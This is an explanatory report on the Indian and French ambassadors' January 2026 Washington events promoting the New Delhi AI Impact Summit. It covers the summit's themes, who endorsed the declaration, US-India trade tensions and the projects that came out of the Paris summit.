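# India's and France's Washington Pitch for the New Delhi AI Impact Summit, January 2026

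## What were the two Washington events, and why were they held?

India hosted the AI Impact Summit, an international meeting on artificial intelligence, in New Delhi from 16 to 20 February 2026. In the month before it, Indian diplomats promoted the summit at two public discussions in Washington. On 15 January the Indian embassy and two American policy organisations held a panel at the US Senate on US-India cooperation on AI. On 30 January the ambassadors of India and France appeared together at a conference held by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. They discussed the Paris AI summit, which their countries had co-chaired a year earlier, and the upcoming one in New Delhi.

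### The summit series

New Delhi was the fourth in a series of AI summits. Britain hosted the first at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023, a small meeting on the dangers of the most advanced AI systems. CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit* puts attendance at no more than 100 people, from 30 countries. At the Seoul summit of 21 and 22 May 2024, AI companies signed a set of safety commitments. The Paris AI Action Summit of 10 and 11 February 2025 drew more than 1,000 participants from over 100 countries, and President Emmanuel Macron shifted the focus to adopting AI and investing in it. New Delhi went further in that direction. Brookings' *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026) describes a gathering of 300,000 people, closer to a trade show than to a policy conference, that focused mainly on diffusion, meaning getting AI into wide everyday use, especially in developing countries. Switzerland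 is to host the next summit in Geneva in 2027.

In both the Indian government's and Brookings's accounts, the summit series moved away from safety, but the government's account places the shift earlier. In a statement that NE Herald carried before the summit, the government associated Bletchley Park with risk, Seoul with ethics and inclusion, and Paris with putting shared principles into practice. Brookings groups Seoul with Bletchley Park under safety and dates the shift to Paris.

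India organized its summit around three guiding themes and seven subject areas, and gave both sets Sanskrit names. The themes, or "sutras", were People, Planet and Progress. *Seven Chakras of the India–AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026), from the government's press office, PIB, describes People as AI that safeguards rights and widens access to services, Planet as energy-efficient AI that also helps with climate action, and Progress as economic and technological advance that includes everyone. Under the sutras were the seven subject areas, or "chakras", each with its own international working group.

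| Chakra | Subject |
|---|---|
| Human Capital | Training people for AI and easing the shift to new kinds of work |
| Inclusion for Social Empowerment | AI systems that suit diverse communities from the design stage on |
| Safe and Trusted AI | Transparency, accountability and shared safeguards |
| Science | AI in research, and scientific collaboration between countries |
| Resilience, Innovation, and Efficiency | AI that needs less energy and fewer resources |
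| Democratizing AI Resources | Fairer access to the basic resources of AI, such as computing power and data |
| AI for Economic Development & Social Good | Uses of AI that raise productivity and serve development |

More than 100 countries took part in the working groups, by PIB's count, and some co-chaired them with India. France co-chaired the group on resilience and Japan the one on safety, as India's ambassador in Tokyo, Nagma Mallick, told an audience there in February. The groups were also responsible for negotiating the statement that governments would adopt at the end of the summit.

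### What made a pre-summit event "official"

Both Washington events were official pre-summit events, a status the Government of India granted through an open call for meetings linked to the summit. Governments, universities, companies, think tanks and charities anywhere in the world could apply. Events could take almost any format, from a workshop to a hackathon, but had to be at least partly in person and take place between 11 August 2025 and 31 January 2026. Successful applicants received official co-branding and a place in the summit's global programme.

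So the label meant that India had accepted an event, not that it had staged or paid for it. An American organisation paid for the one at CSIS. The label was also common. In the statement that NE Herald carried, the government reported more than 1,300 proposals and more than 500 events already held, in India and abroad. An earlier official count, in The Samikhsya's *India AI Impact Summit 2026 to focus on ‘Democratizing AI’*, was about 300. The call promised hosts an active role in shaping what the summit discussed and decided, but with more than 500 events, any one panel can have had only a small part in that. It therefore makes more sense to judge the Washington discussions as publicity and diplomacy than as steps in the negotiation.

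### The Senate panel of 15 January

ORF America, the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP) and the Indian embassy organised the Senate event, according to ORF America's *U.S.-India Strategic Cooperation on AI*. ORF America is the US affiliate of the Observer Research Foundation, a large Indian think tank. SCSP is an American non-profit that studies technological competition between states. Namgya Khampa, the embassy's deputy chief of mission and second-ranking diplomat, gave the keynote.

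Dhruva Jaishankar, ORF America's executive director, then moderated a panel of four:

- Chantal Lakatos, managing director for global government affairs at Lam Research, an American maker of the machines that chip factories use;
- Jeffrey Bean, who manages ORF America's technology policy programme;
- Trisha Ray of the GeoTech Center at the Atlantic Council, another Washington think tank;
- Joe Wang, SCSP's vice-president for global affairs.

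The moderator and half the panel thus worked for the organisers, who had recently run their own dialogue on US-India cooperation in AI and had recommendations from it to present. ORF America lists neither ambassador and no senator among the speakers. France had no part in the event. The phrase "at the U.S. Senate" refers to the venue, and the event was not a hearing.

Accounts of the event differ on who convened it and when. *India-US Forge AI Alliance Ahead of Delhi's Global AI Impact Summit* (2026), by the Indian news agency ANI, quotes an embassy post that names a further convener, the Senate AI Caucus, a bipartisan group of senators interested in the technology. ORF America does not mention the caucus. The accounts may both be right, since outside groups generally need a senator's office to book a room on Capitol Hill, but it is unclear whether the caucus did more than that. ORF America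 dates the event to Thursday 15 January, while ANI put it on Friday in a report datelined 17 January. As an organiser, ORF America is more likely to know the correct day, and ANI was working from the embassy's post, which may have gone up a day later.

### The CSIS conference of 30 January

The second event was larger and more public, and took place on the second-to-last day of India's window for pre-summit events. The Wadhwani AI Center at CSIS ran it jointly with the CSIS chair that studies India and other emerging Asian economies. The agenda in CSIS's *Exploring Global AI Policy Priorities Ahead of the India AI Impact Summit* (2026) lists the ambassadors' session, "Reflections on Paris and Prospects for New Delhi", from 9:20 to 10:00. Gregory Allen, then a senior adviser at the Wadhwani AI Center, moderated it. CSIS later released the conversation as a podcast episode, *The Indian and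 French Ambassadors to the US on Global AI Summits*.

Vinay Kwatra, India's ambassador to the United States, had been ambassador to France from 2017 to 2020 and later served as foreign secretary, the top career post in India's foreign ministry. Laurent Bili, France's ambassador to the United States, represented the country that had hosted the previous summit and was working with India on the next. In *India-AI Impact Summit 2026 to Focus on “People, Planet, and Progress”*, Jayaraman (2026) reported for the *South Asian Herald* that Bili spoke of a "very special partnership" between France and India that goes back decades, and said that in recent months it had centred on AI. Kwatra explained the three sutras and stressed that no developing country had hosted an AI summit of this kind before.

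After the ambassadors' panel, the morning's other two panels covered AI governance and industry in India. The governance panel included Dean Ball of the Foundation for American Innovation, Russ Headlee of the State Department's cyberspace bureau and Shana Mansbach of Fathom, an American non-profit that works on AI policy. Fathom also funded the conference, according to the CSIS event page. The industry panel included Khalil Gharbieh of Microsoft, David Weller of Google and Poornima Shenoy, who represents the Federation of Indian Chambers of Commerce and Industry in the United States.

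Romesh Wadhwani, whose name the AI centre bears, gave the opening keynote. He founded and chairs SymphonyAI, a company that sells AI to businesses, and also chairs the Wadhwani Foundation. He gave his personal impressions of how the major powers approach AI. He said the United States wanted dominance and treated AI as a matter of national security, Europe put regulation ahead of innovation, and China combined political control with compulsory adoption. He called India "the land of practical innovation using AI", with light regulation and large-scale deployment.

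Wadhwani made a bolder forecast in his keynote. He counted fewer than five million AI agents (programs that plan and carry out tasks by themselves) in 2025 and expected their number to grow by more than 200% a year for five years. Within that time, he estimated, between one and five billion agents with general, human-like abilities could be running whole businesses. Growth of 200% a year means tripling, which would turn five million agents into about 1.2 billion after five years, near the low end of his range. Reaching five billion would require the number to roughly quadruple every year. His comparison of countries flattered the Indian hosts by presenting India as the place where AI gets used.

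Ajay Sood, principal scientific adviser to the Indian government, spoke from India. CSIS's advance agenda does not include the speech, but the Wadhwani Foundation's *Exploring Global AI Policy Priorities Ahead of the India AI Impact Summit* (2026) lists it as a special address after the ambassadors' panel. Sood made a more sober case than Wadhwani. Jayaraman reports that he cited International Energy Agency figures showing that data centres used 415 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2024, nearly 1.5% of the world's consumption, and may use 945 by 2030. He argued that AI governance had become a core part of economic strategy. He also proposed judging the New Delhi summit by whether AI's capabilities turn into public value that many people share, a demanding standard that is hard to apply to a five-day meeting.

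### Other events in the same weeks

Washington had at least two more official pre-summit events between the Senate panel and the CSIS conference. On 20 January, the Center for Data Innovation, part of the technology think tank ITIF, held an afternoon of panels with The Dialogue, an Indian policy group. Google sponsored the event. *Advancing Multilateral AI Partnerships* (ITIF, 2026) lists keynotes from Ajay Kumar, the embassy's minister for commerce, and Bethany Morrison, a deputy assistant secretary at the State Department, followed by sessions on adoption, access to computing power, and policy. Speakers came from OpenAI, Amazon Web Services and the Indian conglomerate Mahindra, among others. On 27 January, the Stimson Center, a foreign-policy think tank, held a 90-minute event on open-source AI in US-India relations. *Democratizing AI* (Stimson Center, 2026) lists a Microsoft researcher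 and a Mastercard executive among the speakers.

In all, there were four events in sixteen days, and an Indian diplomat was on the programme of each. Bean spoke at the Senate and on 20 January. Weller and Shenoy appeared on 20 January and at CSIS, as did Aalok Mehta, the director of the Wadhwani AI Center, as a moderator. The embassy was addressing a fairly small circle of policy staff, think-tank researchers and company lobbyists, several of whom must have heard the pitch more than once.

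India and France also joined forces in Tokyo, where their embassies held a "curtain raiser" called "From Paris to Delhi" on 17 February. In *Speech by Ambassador Nagma M. Mallick at the Curtain Raiser Event*, Mallick (2026) presented the two summits as a single journey and gave the official definitions of the sutras almost word for word. The event was too late to count as a pre-summit event under the call, and the summit week in New Delhi had begun the day before. Still, it suggests that the joint appearance at CSIS followed a message the two governments were also using elsewhere, rather than one Kwatra and Bili had devised for an American audience.

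### Why Washington mattered

India nonetheless most needed to win over an American audience, first because the United States had refused to sign the declaration at the Paris summit. Britain also refused, while sixty-one countries and regional blocs signed, including China. DW (2025) reported that Vice-President JD Vance warned there that excessive regulation would deter innovation. According to CSIS, the Americans reportedly disliked the text's emphasis on multilateralism and its references to inclusivity, diversity and the environment. Some European officials were so disappointed with the results that they considered asking for an end to the summits.

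This put India in an awkward position. The Paris text was titled "on inclusive and sustainable artificial intelligence for people and the planet". India had named its first two sutras People and Planet, and one of its seven working groups dealt with inclusion. Kwatra told the CSIS audience that India wanted a comprehensive declaration covering all three sutras. India was therefore asking the Trump administration to accept much of the vocabulary it had rejected a year earlier. The third sutra, Progress, was the theme most likely to appeal to the administration. The United States did endorse the New Delhi Declaration in February. In its analysis, Brookings links the endorsement to the declaration's voluntary, non-binding character and does not credit persuasion in Washington.

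The second reason was commercial. Most of the leading AI companies are American, and India's plans depend on them for chips, models and data centres. The *U.S.–India AI and Emerging Technology Compact*, a report with recommendations for the two governments that SCSP and ORF America published in February, calls the United States "the world’s unmatched leader in frontier AI research". Both organisations exist partly to promote cooperation with the United States, but India's own government also highlights American companies when it advertises its AI infrastructure. The foreign investors that its Press Information Bureau (PIB) singles out are Microsoft, Amazon and Google.

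Relations between India and the United States were poor in January 2026. *Repairing the Breach* (Curtis, Martyn and Gupta, 2026), a study for the Center for a New American Security, traces the damage to two episodes. After a short conflict between India and Pakistan in May 2025, President Donald Trump took credit for the ceasefire. Indian officials contradicted him, and they grew angrier when he received Pakistan's army chief at the White House a month later. In August 2025 Trump raised tariffs on Indian exports to 50%. Half of that was a "reciprocal" tariff, the administration's term for the duties it sets country by country to reduce the US trade deficit. The other half was a penalty for buying Russian oil. Cooperation on technology and defence continued, and American companies kept investing in Indian AI, so AI was one of the few subjects on which Indian diplomats in Washington could still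 bring good news.

Everyone who spoke at the Senate and at CSIS did so while the 50% tariff still stood. Trump announced a deal on social media on 2 February, three days after the ambassadors' panel (ThePrint, 2026). The joint statement followed on 6 February (USTR, *Ambassador Greer Issues Statement on Joint Statement for a Trade Deal*, 2026), though Indian media often give 7 February, presumably because of the time difference. Some accounts understate how bad relations were during the two events because they date the thaw too early. The Compact report refers to a "January 2026 U.S.–India trade agreement", but no agreement was reached that month. Jaishankar, whose organisation co-wrote the report, gives the correct month in a later essay, *A US-India Partnership for the AI Age* (2026).

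"Agreement" is also too strong a word for what the governments announced. The joint statement set out a framework for an interim agreement that they had yet to finish. Its terms appear in the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026):

- The United States would drop the 25% tariff connected with Russian oil, in return for India's commitment to stop buying it, and cut the reciprocal tariff from 25% to 18%.
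- India would remove or lower its tariffs on all American industrial goods and on many farm products.
- India also stated an intention to buy more than $500 billion of American energy, technology and other goods, over five years according to Curtis and colleagues.
- The two countries would expand trade in technology products and negotiate rules on digital trade.

Only part of this took effect at once. The oil-related tariff ended on 7 February, but the law firm Morgan Lewis (2026) noted that American customs officials had told importers the 25% reciprocal rate remained in force for the time being. On 20 February, the last day of the New Delhi summit, the US Supreme Court ruled that the emergency-powers law Trump had relied on did not allow a president to impose tariffs, so negotiators had to start again. On 2 November the White House listed India among the countries Trump had "secured" trade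 deals with, but IANS's *White House lists India among trade deals 'secured' by Trump* (2026) noted that the two sides had still not signed the interim agreement.

Later that month the US Trade Representative proposed a new 25% tariff on Indian goods, capped at 17% if the countries reach a deal, according to The New Indian Express' *India-US trade deal nearing completion, says Piyush Goyal* (2026). Goyal, India's commerce minister, said on 3 December that negotiators had finalised the deal more than once, but circumstances in the United States had then changed. He expected to "cross the hump in the near future", according to Times of Oman's *India-US trade deal finalised multiple times but changing US policies delayed progress* (2026).

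## Was New Delhi a milestone for the Global South?

The New Delhi summit was the first in the series to take place in the Global South, a loose name for the developing countries of Africa, Asia, Latin America and Oceania. On a generous definition, 47 of those countries endorsed its final declaration, up from 20 in Paris. Africa was still thinly represented, with 12 of its 54 states endorsing it. Hosting the summit did little to change who controls AI's chips, models and money.

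### Kwatra's argument

Kwatra said at CSIS that the summit had to reflect what AI means for Global South countries as well as for everyone else, because one of them was hosting it for the first time. He said this was why India had built the summit around the three sutras.

By People, Kwatra meant dignity, cultural diversity and access to the technology. Planet was mainly about where AI is available. He said it should not be centred on one part of the world but be "available for the progress of the planet", as Jayaraman quotes him. He also included frugal innovation under Planet, an Indian term for getting results with few resources. Progress meant that AI should make societies more prosperous and technologically advanced. Kwatra summed up all three with Prime Minister Narendra Modi's phrase, the "need to democratize AI". He explained it as making AI easily accessible to people at large, so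 that they can adopt it, build on it and spread it widely.

Unlike the official explanation of Planet, his did not mention the climate. In his version, all three sutras are about access and development. That suited his argument about the Global South, and may also have suited an American audience whose government had disliked the environmental language in Paris.

### What democratising AI means in practice

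Sunayna Dabas, the Indian embassy's first secretary for strategic technology, gave a more concrete account at the Stimson Center three days before the ambassadors' panel. She named three building blocks that India wants to treat as shared resources: compute (the chips and data centres used to train and run AI models), datasets, and the tools for making models. She said they must be affordable as well as accessible. India also wants to combine AI with its digital public infrastructure, the shared state-backed systems that Indians use to prove who they are and pay each other.

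In CSIS's *Previewing India's AI Impact Summit with MeitY Secretary S. Krishnan* (2025), S. Krishnan, the top civil servant at India's IT ministry, explained how India subsidises computing power. The government first considered paying part of the cost of new computing facilities, but worried that this would limit how much companies built, so it decided to subsidise demand instead. Private operators install the chips and offer computing time at an agreed price, and the government pays part of the bill for start-ups, researchers and students. The money comes from the IndiaAI Mission, which has a budget of about $1.25 billion.

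By May 2026 the mission had made nearly 40,000 GPUs, the processors used for most AI work, available for shared use. Saurabh Garg, the senior official who chaired the summit's working group on democratising AI resources, gave that figure to Carnegie India in Singh and Garg (2026), *Can AI Resources Be Democratized?* These GPUs are useful to universities and small companies, though the largest American AI developers have several times as many in a single data centre.

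Language is the other practical concern. Krishnan said India needs models trained on Indian data, because models without it miss the country's languages and culture. He added that India produces plenty of data, but too little in usable form. Dabas gave the example of Sarvam AI, an Indian company training models from scratch in 22 Indian languages and the six languages of the United Nations. The models work by voice as well as text, because a farmer in a remote district may find it much easier to leave a voice note than to type.

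Krishnan hopes AI will let poorer countries skip a stage of development, as many did when they adopted mobile phones without first building landlines. A country with too few doctors could give the ones it has diagnostic tools, and teachers could get similar help. At the Stimson event, Jibu Elias, a former head of research at the government's IndiaAI initiative, said the difficulty of getting reliable power, land, network connections and permits is an obstacle that slows down even companies that have the capital.

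### Aadhaar and UPI as evidence

Kwatra's main evidence that India can spread AI widely was its record with other technology. He argued that Indian society is comfortable adopting new systems and scaling them up. He cited the Aadhaar identity system and the UPI payment network, which he described as available to all 1.4 billion Indians at practically no cost.

Aadhaar gives each person a 12-digit number and links it to their fingerprints, iris scans and photograph. To check someone's identity, a bank or government office can send the number and a fingerprint to a central database, which confirms whether they match. UPI, the Unified Payments Interface, moves money from one bank account to another. A customer scans a shopkeeper's code with a phone and enters a PIN, and the shopkeeper receives the money within seconds, even if they use different banks. As Krishnan described it, the systems build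 on each other. Proof of identity makes it easier to get a phone connection and a bank account, and digital payments need both.

Kwatra's claim is close to the truth for Aadhaar. Krishnan said that the system covers about 98% of the population and has issued 1.45 billion identities, a total that presumably includes people who have since died.

The claim about UPI depends heavily on what "available to" means. Krishnan counted more than a billion phone connections and said that practically every household has a link to a bank account. But some people have two phone connections, and most households have several people, so neither figure shows that every Indian can pay by phone. He didn't say how many people use UPI, but he said that about 600 million use DigiLocker, a government service that stores official documents such as degree certificates and driving licences. That is an enormous success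 by any normal standard, though it is only about two-fifths of the population.

"No cost" needs a qualification too. Aadhaar and UPI are free or nearly free for their users, but the government and the banks pay to run them.

It is also unclear how relevant either system is to AI. Indians need an Aadhaar number to file taxes and to claim many state benefits, so its spread is weak evidence that they take readily to new technology. UPI is better evidence because people can choose not to use it. But a conversation with an AI model needs far more computing than an identity check or a payment, and it runs on chips that India largely has to import, so somebody has to pay a bill that grows with use.

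Krishnan was more cautious than Kwatra about combining AI with digital public infrastructure. When Gregory Allen asked him what that might look like, he said there were not many obvious uses yet. He thought small loans were the most promising. Banks struggle to judge whether a vegetable seller can repay, because such people have no financial history on paper. UPI creates one, and AI could analyse it cheaply enough to make small loans worthwhile for the bank.

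Aadhaar and UPI support a narrower claim, that the Indian state can build cheap digital systems for a very large and mostly poor population. That experience is useful abroad. Krishnan said India already has digital public infrastructure agreements with many Global South countries and wants to add AI to them.

### How far "first" holds

Kwatra correctly said at CSIS that no Global South country had hosted this summit before. Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (Nolan, 2026) describes it the same way. A report by the Indian news agency IANS, The Morung Express' *India, France frame AI Impact Summit as global south milestone* (2026), attributes to Kwatra the broader, false claim that no "major global AI gathering" had taken place in a Global South country.

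Rwanda had hosted the Global AI Summit on Africa in Kigali ten months earlier, on 3 and 4 April 2025. ENA's *Global AI Summit on Africa Concludes by Launching Africa's AI Council* (2025) reported more than 1,000 participants from 95 countries. The African Union, the digital policy alliance Smart Africa and 52 African countries signed a declaration there, according to CIL (2025), the international law centre at the National University of Singapore. President Paul Kagame said in his opening remarks that Africa must be an active player and not "just a market for AI", as quoted in UNDP's *Key takeaways from the Global AI Summit on Africa*. India's later message was much the same. China has also held its World AI Conference in Shanghai since 2018, though people disagree about whether China still belongs to the Global South.

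India almost certainly knew about these events. It co-chaired the Paris summit and signed the summit's statement, which lists the Kigali summit, the 2025 World AI Conference and a UNESCO forum in Thailand among the next "AI milestones" (Office of the Prime Minister of Canada, 2025).

The co-chairmanship also weakens the claim to be first, because a developing country had already helped to lead the series a year earlier. In New Delhi, India went further and chose the themes itself. It also hosted a wider range of governments than Rwanda had. All the states that signed in Kigali were African, whereas the United States, China, Russia and most of Europe endorsed the New Delhi text. South Centre's *Leading Global AI Governance from Outcomes to Impact* (2026) places the summit among many meetings on AI governance, by the G7, the G20, the BRICS group of emerging economies and UN agencies. Few of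 those have brought so many rich and poor countries together on AI alone.

### Who endorsed the declaration

The endorsers listed by India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) are 90 states, the European Union and the International Fund for Agricultural Development, a UN agency. The table sorts both these states and the signatories of the Paris statement by UN region.

| Region | UN member states | Paris, 2025 | New Delhi, 2026 |
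|---|---|---|---|
| Africa | 54 | 7 | 12 |
| Asia | 47 | 12 | 25 |
| Europe | 43 | 32* | 35 |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 33 | 4 | 13 |
| North America | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Oceania | 14 | 2 | 3 |
| Total | 193 | 58 | 90 |

*Includes the Vatican, which is not a UN member.

Most of the growth since Paris came from developing countries. Excluding Japan, South Korea, Israel, Cyprus, Australia and New Zealand, the number of states that joined from Africa, Asia, Latin America and Oceania rose from 20 to 47, just over half of the New Delhi total. That count is generous because it includes China, Singapore and rich Gulf states, but it is still the best evidence for calling New Delhi a milestone. The number from Latin America and the Caribbean tripled. Among India's neighbours, Bangladesh, Bhutan, the Maldives, Nepal and Sri Lanka all joined the New Delhi text after not signing the Paris one.

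Europe nonetheless remained much better represented than the regions the summit was meant to bring in. About 81% of European states endorsed the declaration, against 53% in Asia, 39% in Latin America and the Caribbean, and 22% in Africa. Pakistan, Vietnam, Thailand, Turkey and Argentina are not on the list of endorsers.

The 12 African states that endorsed the New Delhi declaration are Botswana, Egypt, Ethiopia, Gambia, Kenya, Mauritius, Morocco, Mozambique, Rwanda, Senegal, Seychelles and Tanzania. The number of African signatories has risen slowly. Only Nigeria, Kenya and Rwanda signed at Bletchley Park, according to Condia's *Nigeria, Kenya and Rwanda to ensure AI safety with 'The Bletchley Declaration'*, and seven African states signed in Paris. Three of those seven, Nigeria, South Africa and Djibouti, are missing from the New Delhi list, as is the African Union's commission, which also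 signed in Paris. South Africa is the only one of the 11 BRICS members named by South Centre that did not endorse the New Delhi declaration.

It is not clear why Nigeria and South Africa did not sign. Neither objects to such statements in principle, since both signed in Paris and both are listed as signatories in AI Expo Africa's *Africa Declaration on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the Kigali text. India had also courted Nigeria. The Free Press Journal's *AI Impact Summit 2026 To Reshape Global AI Discourse* reports that an Indian envoy offered Nigerian developers, start-ups and public institutions the chance to build AI systems at lower cost. India also delayed the declaration for a day to "maximise" the number of signatories, as its IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, told reporters in eNCA's *AI summit statement delayed to 'maximise' signatories* (2026). The governments that did not sign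 may have disliked the text, or they may not have cleared it in time.

### Who attended and who ran the working groups

The leaders' guest list was also weighted towards Europe. Two days before the summit, High Commission of India, Colombo's *World Leaders at the India-AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026) listed 20 foreign leaders who were due to attend, 11 of them European. The other nine were the presidents of Brazil and Sri Lanka, the prime ministers of Bhutan, Kazakhstan and Mauritius, the vice-presidents of Bolivia, Guyana and Seychelles, and the crown prince of Abu Dhabi. The only African countries on the list, Mauritius and Seychelles, are Indian Ocean island states with fewer than 1.5 million people between them. More than 45 countries were to send ministers, so other African governments may have taken part at that level.

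China endorsed the declaration but sent few people. In *Global AI Summit Shows Optimism*, a report by the education company DeepLearning.AI, a participant calls the Chinese presence "almost nonexistent". The summit's dates clashed with Chinese New Year.

Developing countries had a stronger position in the working groups. Krishnan said about 14 countries were co-chairing the seven groups with India. Egypt and Kenya co-chaired the one on democratising AI resources, the subject closest to Kwatra's argument, and more than 30 countries took part in it. Garg said the group deliberately started from what held developing countries back, rather than from the positions of the leading AI powers. He said the problems were much the same everywhere: too little computing power, too little good data, and dependence on foreign infrastructure. The group also consulted civil society organisations and others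 outside the official process, he said. This is the chairman's own account, but the choice of co-chairs fits it. Two African governments therefore had more influence on the summit's plans for access than the list of endorsers would suggest.

### Hosting and power

Many critics accepted that the summit's location mattered but doubted that the summit would change much. Research ICT Africa's *The India AI Impact Summit established an AI governance agenda* (2026) reports that experts questioned whether the meeting and its declaration could alter the course of international AI governance. DFRLab's *From Delhi to Geneva, what's next for AI governance?* (2026) is more positive. It credits countries from Africa, Latin America and Asia with shaping the tone of the debate, "if not yet the substance", and argues that the summit's influence will depend on how well it connects with the UN's new work on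 AI. This connection matters for representation because poor countries that were not on the list in New Delhi have a seat at the UN.

Ownership of the technology is a harder problem. In Brookings' *What to expect from the India AI Impact Summit* (2026), Elham Tabassi, who directs the think tank's AI initiative, says that when a few countries or companies hold the most advanced AI, the others come to depend on them and may have to accept rules they didn't write. Her colleague Cameron Kerry points out that India itself builds heavily on American models and also uses those of the Chinese company DeepSeek. As host, India can set the summit's agenda, but it has no control over what those companies charge or whom they supply.

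Some Indian critics object to democratising AI, at least as the government practises it. BehanBox's *We need to remove the halo around AI* (2026) argues that spreading a technology is not in itself a public good, and cites the harm social media has done to young people. On this view, Indian policy mostly helps companies, through subsidised computing, public datasets and tax breaks, and neglects the country's social problems. BehanBox wants less deference to the market. Meghna Bal, who directs the Esya Centre, a think tank in New Delhi, takes nearly the opposite position. Her *India's Global AI Vision Needs Reform at Home* (2026) says the call for democratised AI will not be credible until India changes its rules on data access, government purchasing and computing so that start-ups can compete. Both doubt that calling for democratised AI abroad will widen access at home.

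Supporters reply that choosing the questions is a form of influence. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, has attended all four summits. In Singh and Cuéllar (2026), *From Bletchley Park to Delhi and What Comes Next*, he says India brought the perspective of societies still acquiring technology and economic opportunity, along with questions about serving many languages and doing more with less computing power. People on the conference floor talked about crop yields, public services and jobs. The Carnegie Endowment reports, in its account of another working group, that leading with the risk of human extinction would have been the wrong way to introduce the subject to countries that hope to use AI in hospitals and schools.

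India also replies that it will share what it has. Krishnan said in 2025 that India was willing to let Global South countries use its AI models, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *India to Open Its AI Tools to the Global South* (2025). Garg's working group produced a charter on spreading access to AI, which governments "take note of" in the declaration as voluntary and non-binding. The group also proposed MAITRI, a platform where governments, universities and companies would offer datasets, models, computing time or expertise to countries that lack them. This proposal addresses the critics' main complaint more directly than anything else the summit produced, because it is about sharing the resources themselves.

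But the platform was still mostly a plan when Garg discussed it in May. India and its partners still had to settle its architecture, sign up the first contributors and agree on rules for sharing data across borders. He expected governments, industry, charities and development agencies to fund it, and said the details would have to be worked out.

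## What did France say the Paris summit had achieved?

Laurent Bili told the CSIS audience that the Paris AI Action Summit had shifted the international debate towards the benefits of AI and left behind several lasting projects. The debate did shift, though France was not alone in pushing for this. The projects exist but are modest so far, and the best known, the International AI Safety Report, is a British project that began at Bletchley Park.

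### Bili's review of Paris

Gregory Allen asked Bili what the summit's main successes had been, where it had fallen short and what he would advise India to do. In CSIS's recording, Bili said the first goal was to change the global narrative. He wanted governments to be less defensive about safety and to think about what AI could do for work, culture, health and the environment. He then listed results: an organisation called Current AI, an international coalition on sustainable AI, the publication of the Safety Report, and dozens of projects, which he did not name, that use AI for the public good.

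The French ambassador admitted only mild shortcomings, most of which would apply to almost any AI summit. He said AI moves so fast that governments always risk falling behind, and he worried that countries would end up with conflicting rules. He also said the Paris summit had only started to bring in more countries, and he expected New Delhi to go further. He did not mention a failure specific to Paris, where the United States and Britain refused to sign the declaration, though as ambassador in Washington he had an obvious reason not to raise it.

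Allen, who has no stake in defending the French summit, agreed that it had changed the narrative. He said people had talked about safety for six months after Bletchley Park and about company commitments after Seoul, and that Paris had brought a more optimistic and practical tone. It is harder to say how much of this change was due to France, because the Trump administration had taken office three weeks before the summit and was pushing the discussion in the same direction.

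### Current AI

Current AI is a non-profit that wants to build a "public option" for AI, meaning tools that anyone can use for free and that no company owns. It launched at the Paris summit with $400 million in promised funding. In *Governments, philanthropies and tech companies launch new partnership* (2025), Current AI named the French government, Google, Salesforce and the MacArthur and McGovern foundations among its funders. An AFP report, *11 tech bosses back launch of 'public interest' AI partnership*, also lists the governments of Germany, Finland, Chile and Nigeria. France's share, reported as €100 million in The Next Web's *A $400M nonprofit backed by France and DeepMind*, was about a quarter of the total.

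Current AI hopes to mobilise $2.5 billion over five years. In July 2026 The Next Web put commitments so far at a little over $400 million, so the total had barely grown in 17 months. Current AI made its first grants in June, to four organisations in Kenya, Lebanon and the Brazilian Amazon. They totalled $3.2 million, less than 1% of the money promised. The grants pay for datasets in more than 50 African languages, offline tools that keep Indigenous communities' data in the Amazon, and tools for auditing AI systems.

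Ayah Bdeir, the chief executive, told reporters that "scale is not always the measure" and called thinking in terms of scale a habit of big technology companies. That is a reasonable defence of a small grant that does its job, but it does not fit well with what she told an audience in New Delhi in February. Digital Watch's *Inclusive AI* (2026) summarises her as saying that the dominant companies are so large that a real alternative has to be just as ambitious. The slow start may be partly because Bdeir took over only in January 2026, almost a year after the launch.

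The pace picked up after that. Current AI's first joint product was a pocket-sized device called Suno Sutra, which its engineers built in about six weeks with Bhashini, the Indian government's language technology unit. It answers spoken questions in 22 Indian languages without an internet connection. In the main application, for people with impaired sight, the user takes a photograph and asks about it aloud, and the device then works through five steps:

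1. A speech recognition model turns the question into text.
2. A translation model puts the text into English.
3. A language model looks at the photograph and answers in English.
4. The translation model puts the answer back into the user's language.
5. A speech model reads it out.

Bhashini's engineers fitted all this on a handheld device by "quantising" the models, which means storing their numbers with fewer digits to save memory. This usually makes models somewhat less accurate, but Shalindra Pal Singh of Bhashini said his team had avoided any loss.

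The design gives people who don't speak English access, but its language model still works in English. Abhishek Singh, one of the Indian officials in charge of the summit, told the same session about a young woman from a tribal community in Jharkhand who was labelling images for an AI dataset. She correctly marked an insect as good for the plant, where the expected label was a pest. A translation model can't supply that kind of local knowledge if the language model never learned it.

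In July 2026 Current AI released Alpha Chat, a chatbot that ten organisations, including Hugging Face, Mozilla and the MIT Media Lab, built in seven weeks. It runs on Apertus, a Swiss language model whose makers published the model along with its training data and methods. *Apertus becomes the foundation model of Current AI's new chatbot*, from EPFL, the Swiss university that helped develop Apertus, describes Alpha Chat as experimental and the first step in a 12-month project. The chatbot does not pose as a person, shows users how much energy they have used and lets them delete all their data with one click.

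Current AI also published a catalogue of open-source AI that month. The software developer Simon Willison noted in *Open Source AI Gap Map* (2026) that the catalogue's first version covered 421 products in depth and left another 24,400 items unsorted. The catalogue could help Current AI decide where to spend. So far, though, the organisation's output consists of prototypes and small grants, and Bili was crediting Paris with an institution that had yet to show it could compete for users.

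### The coalition on sustainable AI

The Coalition for Sustainable AI is a network of companies, research institutes and associations that want AI to use less energy and to help with environmental problems. France coordinates it with two UN bodies, the Environment Programme (UNEP) and the International Telecommunication Union (ITU). UNEP (2025) counted more than 100 partners at the launch in Paris, including 37 technology companies and 11 countries. By spring 2026 the coalition had about 220 members, with 23 countries and international organisations as official supporters.

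The coalition is easy to join. It is not a legal entity, and members don't have to contribute money, so the three coordinators presumably cover the running costs. Members endorse a shared vision and get publicity for their own projects in return, according to Coalition for Sustainable AI's *Coalition for Sustainable Artificial Intelligence*.

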